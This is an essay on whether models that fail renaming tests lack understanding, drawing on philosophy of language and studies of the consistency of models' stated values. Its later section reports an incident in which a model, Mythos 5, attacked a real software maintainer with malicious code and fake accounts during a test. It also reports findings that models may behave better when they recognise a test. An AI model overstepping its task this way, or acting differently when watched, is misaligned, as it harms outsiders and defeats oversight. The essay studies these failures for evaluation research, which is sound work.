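### Pierre's two names for London

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a man who would fail a renaming test without misunderstanding either name. *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* (Lewis, 1981) quotes the story at length. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a beautiful city called "Londres", and says that Londres is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and says that London is not pretty. He never realises that the two names refer to the same city.

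Pierre's answer to "Is London pretty?" therefore depends on the language of the question. But he uses "Londres" as other French speakers do and "London" as his neighbours do, so there is no good reason to say he misunderstands either word. Kripke adds that Pierre may be a leading logician, who would never knowingly accept a contradiction. In Kripke's view, Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen".

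Another of Kripke's examples involves only one name. Peter has heard of Paderewski, a pianist. He then hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski and, doubting that politicians are musical, assumes that this is someone else. In fact, they were the same man. Peter could say both that Paderewski had musical talent and that he had none, depending on whether he meant the pianist or the statesman.

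Lewis shows that Pierre's beliefs fit together by describing a world in which they would all be true. In that world, someone has made Bristol beautiful and renamed it, and the French call it "Londres". London has decayed into slums, and the French hardly mention it. Nothing in that world would surprise Pierre, so his beliefs don't contradict each other from his own point of view. Lewis uses the example to reject a simple theory of what belief sentences mean, and doesn't claim to have solved Kripke's puzzle.

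A model that can't match two names is like Kripke's Pierre, who doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. Its conflicting answers about Tylenol and acetaminophen could both be right if the two were different drugs. Pythia-12B may often fail for this reason, since it matched aliases barely better than chance. This explains less of the household agents' failures, because they could match most of the synonyms.

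The second premise should therefore say that anyone who grasps the referent *and knows that both names refer to it* will give the same answer under either name. The argument then applies only to models that can match the names. Even with this condition, the premise describes an ideal reasoner better than it describes people. A patient who knows that Tylenol is acetaminophen can still take it with a cold remedy that has acetaminophen on the label. Most people would say that she forgot or didn't think, not that she doesn't understand the word "Tylenol".

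### Elms and beeches

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He knew little more about either tree than that it was common and lost its leaves in winter. Yet when he said "elm", he was talking about elms. If he had pointed at an elm and called it a beech, he would have said something false.

Putnam explained this with what he called the division of linguistic labour. Most people who buy a gold ring can't test whether it is gold, but they can still talk about gold because some people can test it and everyone else relies on them. In the same way, an ordinary speaker's "elm" refers to the trees that experts would identify as elms.

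This is a problem for the first premise, because "grasping the referent" could mean two things. If it means being able to identify the thing, then Putnam didn't understand "elm", and most people don't understand many of the words they use. If it means only being able to use the word to talk about the thing, then he did understand the word. But a person can do that while knowing almost nothing about the tree, so it doesn't guarantee the same answer under every name. The first premise is therefore plausible only with this weaker meaning, and the second premise only with the stronger one.

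A critic could reply that Putnam knew he couldn't pick out an elm and would have said so if asked, whereas models often answer confidently, as Gemini 3 Flash did about invented drugs. This is a real difference between models and careful speakers, but a renaming test that scores answers only as right or wrong can't detect it.

### The robustness strategy

Critics can make a more cautious argument that doesn't depend on a theory of names. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call it the robustness strategy and compare it to a tutor's doubts about a student. The student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor begins to suspect that the student has cheated or memorised the answers. Applied to a model, the reasoning is:

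1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. It fails on one of those tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere.

This argument only lowers confidence that the model understands, so a single counterexample like Pierre doesn't refute it. Its strength depends on whether something else explains the failure better.

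The best-known example tests false beliefs rather than names. In a standard psychological test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside and reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models passed tests like this about as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then changed details of the story so that Sam no longer had any reason to expect chocolate. The table shows how likely GPT-3.5, from 2022, was to complete two sentences with "chocolate".

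| Story | "She believes that the bag is full of…" | "She loves eating…" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

GPT-3.5 mostly kept the familiar answer after the story had changed. The changes alter the right answer, so these aren't renaming tests, and each result comes from a single story. The story in which Sam can't read is also a little unfair, because the sentence requires her to believe something about the contents when she has no reason to. In an earlier version of the transparent-bag story, even an accidental double space made "chocolate" the more likely ending for the second sentence.

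*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) offers a different explanation for such failures. Models did significantly better when the story stated the inferences people make on their own. For the transparent bag, one such inference would be that Sam looks at the bag and sees the popcorn. A model could miss this step and fail, even if it can reason about beliefs once it has the facts. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes similar findings for GPT-4 (2023). GPT-4 passed the original version of a harder false-belief test but failed some reworded versions, and research traced many errors to a poor grasp of the situation rather than an inability to represent beliefs.

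### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what a speaker knows (competence) from what the speaker does on a given occasion (performance). Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake usually knows the right form. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the distinction for language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, so the term doesn't presuppose human-like knowledge. They argue that researchers readily accept that a model can perform well without competence but rarely consider that a competent model can perform badly.

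They describe three things that can hide a model's competence, and each could affect a renaming test.

A test may require a skill it isn't meant to measure. A model often does worse when researchers ask it which of two sentences is better English than when they compare the probabilities it gives to the sentences. Asking a model whether two names refer to the same thing adds the same kind of requirement, because the model has to make a judgment about words.

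A model may also fail because it has too little computation to reach the answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model called Huginn, which can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The models in ChemIDBench couldn't reason in writing before answering, so some of them might have done better if they had been able to.

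Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, develop a general method while they still contain memorised answers, and for a time those answers lower their scores on new sums. Something similar may happen when a familiar name in a program triggers an old answer, as it sometimes did for GPT-4o.

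Ullman would reply that if a model's capacity fails under trivial changes, it isn't the capacity people claimed the model had. Suppose a machine gets 100 products such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorised a multiplication table and never learned to multiply. Ullman therefore thinks failures should count for more than the average.

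This is a good reason not to rely on averages, but the example doesn't quite settle whether failure shows a lack of understanding. Many people who can multiply would also fail to work out 213 × 261 in their heads. We can tell them apart from someone who has memorised a multiplication table by giving them pen and paper, which adds no knowledge of arithmetic.

Remedies for failed renaming tests differ in the same way. Time to reason is like pen and paper. If a model connects two names once it can reason in writing, it had the information all along, and its earlier failure was in performance. But a program that replaces "novel" with "book" in an agent's instructions makes the connection for the agent. The agent's later success shows that it could do the household task, but not that it could work out which object the instruction meant, which is what the synonyms tested. By this standard, Ullman's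 reply applies to the agents with respect to that narrower skill.

Critics and defenders also have to agree on which capacity is in question. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. A British doctor who prescribes paracetamol but has never heard of Tylenol would fail some questions about Tylenol, but nobody would say she doesn't understand the drug. A renaming failure is weak evidence against understanding if understanding a drug means knowing what it does, but direct evidence if it includes recognising the drug under the names patients use. Much of the disagreement about what the RABBITS results show could come from different definitions of understanding.

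### Comparing models with people

People also give familiar answers to altered questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this mistake to one that language models have made with a riddle. In the original version, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says, "That boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even when the story said that the mother had died in the crash, or that the surgeon was a man.

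People who make this kind of mistake can plainly reason, so the mistake doesn't prove an inability to reason. The comparison doesn't show that people and models make such mistakes equally often, and Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less vulnerable to the surgeon riddle than models are.

A limited search found no human accuracy scores on comparable renaming tests, such as doctors or patients answering the same questions with brand and generic drug names, or programmers reading the same program with accurate and misleading names. It is therefore unclear whether a 4-point drop on RABBITS is larger or smaller than a doctor's would be.

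Human scores would mean little unless people and models were tested under comparable conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes the idea of a "species-fair" comparison from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently do expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

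Firestone recommends three ways of making comparisons fairer, and each suggests a change to renaming tests:

- Give the machine human limits. A model could answer drug questions without a database if the doctors have no reference book.
- Give people the machine's limits. Image-recognition programs label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until people have to choose from the same list of labels. They then tend to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict. Programmers could likewise have a few seconds to answer when the model has no room to reason, and plenty of time when it does.
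- Use different materials if the same ones would test different things. Doctors and models don't find the same names familiar, so researchers could choose rare names for each group separately, by asking the doctors and by counting names in training data.

Instructions also affect performance. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people did better than language models at complicated grammar, but the people had received training and feedback while the models had seen no examples. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they matched or outperformed people.

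A fair comparison can also confirm a difference. Researchers wondered whether chimpanzees failed to learn English only because their throats couldn't produce the sounds, so they taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. In an example from Firestone, nine image-recognition networks could learn whether two shapes were touching but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The usual explanations for an unfair comparison didn't apply, since the networks and people chose between the same two answers. If models still did much worse than doctors after a fair renaming test, it would be reasonable to conclude that they connect names less well than doctors do.

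### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that a language model's words refer to anything, whatever the model scores on a test. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. A renaming test can't settle this, because a system could in principle learn from text alone to give the same answer for "Tylenol" as for "acetaminophen". On this view, passing would show only that the model had learned more about form. The argument applies less directly to current models trained on images as well as text.

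Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reach a different conclusion, using the example of a student called Luke. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, when in fact Kurt Gödel did. If Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Ants that traced the same sentence in the sand by chance would not be saying anything about anyone.

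Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano himself. This explanation relies on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's training text has the same kind of history, since its words come from people who used them to refer to things. That may be enough to make the model's words refer too, even if the model has no access to the history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also applies Kripke's version of externalism to AI.

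If this is right, "Tylenol" and "acetaminophen" refer to the same drug in a model's answers whether or not the model connects them. A failed renaming test then shows that the model doesn't know the names refer to the same thing, or doesn't use that knowledge. It isn't evidence that the names fail to refer. Anyone who says the model has contradicted itself about one drug is already assuming that both names refer to that drug.

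Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Their argument depends on whether a model counts as a member of a language community, and one of the two reasons for doubt they discuss is that using a word may require drawing some of the inferences other speakers draw, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". They expect models to draw such inferences, because models learn connections between words. Renaming tests are relevant to this doubt, but it would become serious only if a model missed nearly all the usual inferences under one name.

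The other doubt is that a speaker may have to intend to use a word as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have this intention, but they warn against requiring more of models than of young children, who can hardly explain what a language community is.

On a third view, renaming tests are directly relevant to reference. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to picturing a word as a hook attached to a thing. Nobody can look inside another person's mind to check for the hook. People judge that someone is referring to Paris from how she uses the word: whether she can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, draw sensible conclusions and recognise the same city when it comes up again. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. Human profiles also draw on perception and memory, while any profile a model has would come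 second-hand, from the traces of people's word use in text.

Such a profile includes recognising the same thing under a new description, so a failed renaming test reveals a gap in it. Rhee cites research in which the same internal units helped BERT express a fact across different wordings, which is evidence that parts of a profile can survive rewording. When Saadi and Wang taught models a false use for a drug under its common name, it seldom carried over to the drug's SMILES code, which is evidence of a gap.

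However, a model with a gap may still have a profile. Pierre has a gap too, and he still refers to London. Rhee doesn't say how much of a profile a model needs before its words refer, so on this view a renaming test can make reference more or less plausible but can't prove it or rule it out.

### What a passed test shows

A simple program could pass a renaming test perfectly by replacing every brand name with its generic name and then looking up the question in a list of exam questions and answers. Its net drop and flip rate would both be zero. A program that always chose the first option would have the same two scores, but its low accuracy would reveal the problem.

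Millière and Rathkopf argue that a machine with a general method for addition is competent at it even if no human adds that way, while a machine with a giant table of memorised sums isn't, because it can't deal with a sum that isn't in the table. They warn against dismissing a model's success merely because it works differently from a person. Ullman holds that a machine can pass a human test and still be suspect, because people also consider how it probably produced its answers. The two positions are compatible, because how a machine works affects which new cases it can handle, and it doesn't have to work like a human mind to handle them.

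Passing is therefore weak evidence if the questions are close to ones the model has already seen, such as a famous puzzle with new names. Grzankowski and colleagues count changing the characters' names in a false-belief story as a minor variation, and suggest that a model trained on the original story has arguably seen the new one too. They don't say how different a question must be to count as new, and they note that people's scores also depend on what they have practised.

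Saadi and Wang taught a model new facts about molecules under one name and asked about them under another. This kind of test is harder to pass because a table of old questions and answers would not contain the new facts. If the model reliably gave the new fact for the right drug and not for unrelated ones, it must have used the connection between the two names.

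## What renaming tests imply for the concepts and values that models state

Suppose a shop tells its customer-service model never to lie. The model refuses when a manager asks it to "lie to" a customer about a faulty heater. But when the manager asks it to "manage the customer's expectations", it writes the false message. The model's honesty depends on the word "lie". A tester who used only that word would conclude that the model was honest, and anyone could get the false message by rewording the request.

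In tests with drug names, some models that can match a brand name with a generic name don't use the match when they answer, so it is worth checking whether the same happens with words for values. But value words, unlike drug names, usually have no exact substitute.

### Neutral changes and loaded redescription

Some changes to a moral question should never affect the answer, such as labelling the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B, calling the buyer Maria instead of Anna, or writing "buy" instead of "purchase" in a definition of fraud. If one of these changes a model's answer, the model has made a mistake, as in any renaming test.

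Loaded redescription uses a phrase that also conveys an assumption or a judgment, such as "collateral damage" for "civilian deaths". "Collateral damage" usually means unintended harm from an attack on a military target, and it can include damage to buildings. "Civilian deaths" leaves open whether the attackers meant to kill civilians. Someone who condemns an attack that caused "civilian deaths" but hesitates to condemn one that caused "collateral damage" may have reasonably inferred that the deaths were unintended, so the changed answer can be legitimate. The change is much harder to defend if the question already states how many people died and what the attackers intended, because the phrase then adds no facts.

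People seldom agree that two value words refer to the same thing. A chemist can test whether a Tylenol tablet contains acetaminophen, but no measurement shows whether "dishonest" and "deceptive" apply to the same acts. Many people would call a true but misleading statement deceptive without calling it a lie. "Murder" differs from "killing" because it implies that the killing was wrong, which is often the point in dispute.

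In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore gave a more general reason to expect disagreement. If someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant", it still makes sense to ask whether pleasant things are good. This doesn't prove that the two words apply to different things, since it once made sense to ask whether Hesperus was Phosphorus, though both are names for Venus. But astronomers could answer that question by observation, and there is no agreed way to answer the one about "good".

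### Defining a concept and applying it

A model can also fail to apply a concept when the word for it stays the same. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, the fake settlements of Russian legend.

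Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haiku as a result. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant text as valid or invalid, and call the correct interpretation *f*\*. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that people answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but disagrees with it somewhere else.

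The researchers used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to say whether examples fitted a concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

When models had defined a concept correctly, their "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing them. The 0.55 is double the error rate, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1. The models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The other two rates are ordinary error rates.

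Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models' misconceptions were consistent or conflicting. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. Qwen2-VL had the highest potemkin rates for classifying and writing examples but contradicted itself only about 6% of the time, so its errors may come more from stable misconceptions than from conflicting ones.

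The study's main weakness is that it has no human scores. A person who can define a Shakespearean sonnet may still write a line with the wrong rhythm, and the researchers would count the same slip by a model as a potemkin. They reply with examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make. They also found that requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition improved later answers only modestly, so the ease of defining a concept doesn't fully explain the failures. But some of the literary tasks depend on how words sound, which a model trained on text learns only indirectly, so failing at those may reveal little about its grasp of other concepts.

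This test changes the task instead of the name, so it isn't a renaming test, and none of its three subjects is about morality. It still matters for values because a model could define deception perfectly and fail to identify it in a sales message it was writing.

### Opinions under different wordings and formats

Findings differ on how stable models' stated values are. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found them fairly stable. They put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to models including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and compared the answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages.

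Their measure of inconsistency is 0 if the answers never change and about 0.46 if a model switches completely from one of two options to the other. On related questions about the same US topic, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 and a group of 84 people averaged 0.29. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. Like people, the chat models were much less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights.

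The comparison with people probably overstates how consistent the models are relative to people. Moore and colleagues used the probabilities that models gave to each multiple-choice option, but people could give only one answer. A person who leans slightly towards "yes" on one question and slightly towards "no" on the next therefore counts as completely reversing, while a model whose probability of "yes" moves from 51% to 49% counts as almost perfectly consistent. A model with no opinion could also score well by staying near 50% on both questions.

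*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found much less stability. The researchers introduced each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, an online quiz, with ten differently worded requests for the model's opinion. Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, when asked for its "thoughts", GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, but it disagreed when asked for its "view".

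A statement counts as contradictory if even one of its ten answers differs from the rest, so these counts are higher than the flip rate, the chance that two wordings get conflicting answers. Two answers picked at random conflict 20% of the time if nine agree and one differs, and 56% of the time if the ten split evenly. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 37% of the statements, which implies a flip rate of roughly 7 to 21%.

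The models' answers also depended on the format. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them when writing freely, for instance in a blog post. Mistral did the same with 23 statements. Neither model showed the opposite pattern on any statement, which suggests that the format itself encouraged agreement or disagreement, whatever the statement was about.

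Moore and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Röttger and colleagues because they tested larger models. Differences in scoring and in the choice of questions probably contribute too. The Political Compass statements all ask for a political or moral opinion, whereas Moore and colleagues included uncontroversial topics such as national parks, on which chat models were more consistent. Röttger and colleagues also had to pressure the models to choose, because without pressure even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements. In their paraphrase test, they told the models that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose.

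Size can't be the whole explanation, because Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found instability in five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 180 questions from international opinion surveys, they either reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. Moore and colleagues found GPT-4o fairly consistent, so a model's opinions may change less when a question is reworded than when its format changes.

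In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. When it had to favour one country, it ranked some above others. When "no preference" was an option, it chose that for every pair. GPT-4o didn't necessarily contradict itself, because the forced choice gave it no way to answer neutrally. Someone who values two lives equally will still pick one if they have to. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is unbiased, since it may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer.

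### Newer models and reasoning

Models from 2025 and 2026 seem to state more stable values, especially when they reason before answering. *VALCON* (2026) reports consistency scores of 98.9% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B and 71.0% for the standard version. The two versions may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. A high score can also be misleading, according to the study. Qwen3-14B scored well partly because only 9.2% of the cases it generated violated a value, which left few chances for it to be inconsistent.

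*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly reports that value profiles are more tightly clustered in larger and later Qwen models. Tighter clustering shows that a model's answers vary less, but it doesn't show that the model's values are good.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) sets a harder test by changing how much of a value an outcome contains. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer that outcome when the feature that makes it desirable becomes stronger. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if a better version never won less often than a worse one.

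| Model (2026) | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, and the largest model was not the most coherent. The standard is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. These results can't show whether a model's values depend on particular words, because the outcomes themselves differ, not just the words for them.

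Some inconsistency has nothing to do with values. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original logic questions correctly but was consistent across all rewordings of a question only 86.6% of the time. Researchers who find a similar rate for moral questions would need to compare it with the rate for factual questions of the same length and difficulty before attributing the inconsistency to weak values.

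### The same text under another author's name

Another kind of test keeps a text the same and changes only its stated author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on 24 political and social topics. Each model rated every text once with no author named and nine times with a different author named each time, which gave 192,000 ratings in all.

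With no author named, average agreement was above 90%. When the author was labeled "a person from China", all four models agreed less. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, averaging 6.2 points across all topics and 24.4 on international politics. On international politics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 was not statistically significant.

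In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a text supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. An author's nationality doesn't make an argument about Taiwan's status any better or worse, though it can affect what a text means, for instance if the text mentions "our government". The drop to 0% is therefore good evidence that an irrelevant label changed the model's stated opinion. The effect depends on the subject, since DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with texts about the war in Gaza under the Chinese label.

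### What a model calls harmful and what it does

A model that gives stable answers may still not act on them. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), describes a July 2026 security test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, with its usual cyber safeguards off.

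Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", which implies that they were simulated characters. The model supplied this loaded term itself, so a test in which researchers choose all the words would not detect it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation to test whether better information would have stopped the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

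After about four additions, Mythos 5 stated more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even after all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The gap here is more like the one between defining a concept and applying it. This isn't strictly a renaming test, because the model's conduct stayed the same when it should have changed.

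The explicit ban worked far better than the facts that made the attack wrong. The model's restraint may have depended more on instructions than on concern about harm. Or it may have seldom considered the harm while working, but done so when asked directly. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. If the second explanation is right, the failure is similar to a model not using a link it has learned between two names.

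Even when Mythos 5 considered whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. It took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found was for the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on.

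Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

Newer Anthropic models did better. In a separate test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra's output described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so it might behave differently in a real environment.

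The improvement in Anthropic's models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models considered this much more often. They may have behaved better because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from this and how much from better values.

### From drug names to values

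The drug results support caution about the values that models state. A correct statement under one wording is weak evidence of what a model will say under another, and weaker evidence of what it will do. As in the robustness strategy, each failure lowers confidence that the model has the value.

The size of the accuracy drops in renaming tests doesn't carry over to the values that models state. Few texts connect a molecule's SMILES code with its medical use, but many discuss lying, misleading and cheating in similar terms. Developers can also train a model to be honest using many different wordings and situations. Values might therefore hold up much better than facts about molecules when the wording changes. A moral question can also state all the relevant facts, and having those facts in the question helped models cope with renamed program code.

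But training on many wordings may not cover every kind of task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They had too little information about the training to test this.

Someone who wants help with a fraud can keep rephrasing the request to get a model to act against its stated values, whereas patients generally don't choose between "Tylenol" and "acetaminophen" to make a model fail. If each wording had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but repeated attempts can still succeed when the average failure rate is low, so a test of values should also report the results for the worst wording.

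### A test for values

None of these studies changed only a value word while keeping the facts and the task the same. A test could do this with a model that sells a used car for its owner. The records show that the brakes failed an inspection last week, and a buyer asks whether the car is safe to drive. An honest reply has to mention the brakes. The test would then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Example | Honest reply |
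|---|---|---|
| None | Repeat the same scenario | Mentions the fault |
| Neutral | Give the buyer another name | Mentions the fault |
| Value word with a fixed definition | Replace "honest" in the owner's rules with "candid" or an invented word, defined the same way | Mentions the fault |
| Loaded phrase, same facts | Call the failed brakes "a maintenance opportunity" | Mentions the fault |
| Relevant fact | State that a mechanic has since repaired the brakes and they passed a new inspection | Doesn't warn of a current fault |

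The fixed definition avoids disputes over whether two value words mean the same thing. The repeated scenario measures random variation. A model that warns every buyer regardless of the evidence would look perfectly consistent if the test didn't also change a fact.

For each version, researchers should ask the model whether a reply that leaves out the brakes would be dishonest, and separately have it write and send the reply as one step in a long sales job. If a loaded phrase changes what the model does but not its judgment, the model can recognise dishonesty but doesn't act on it. If both change, the phrase has affected what the model recognises as dishonest.

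People who don't know the test's purpose should check that the versions state the same facts, and a separate group should answer the questions as a human comparison. Researchers would need many scenarios covering several values, and would need to run each version at least three times. They should report how many replies stop being honest and how many become honest after each change in wording, and keep some wordings secret so that developers can't train on them.

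The hardest part would be preventing the model from recognising the test. The scenarios should look like ordinary work, and researchers should check the model's reasoning, where they can, for signs that it suspects a test. Excluding runs with such signs wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the remaining runs may differ from the excluded ones in other ways.
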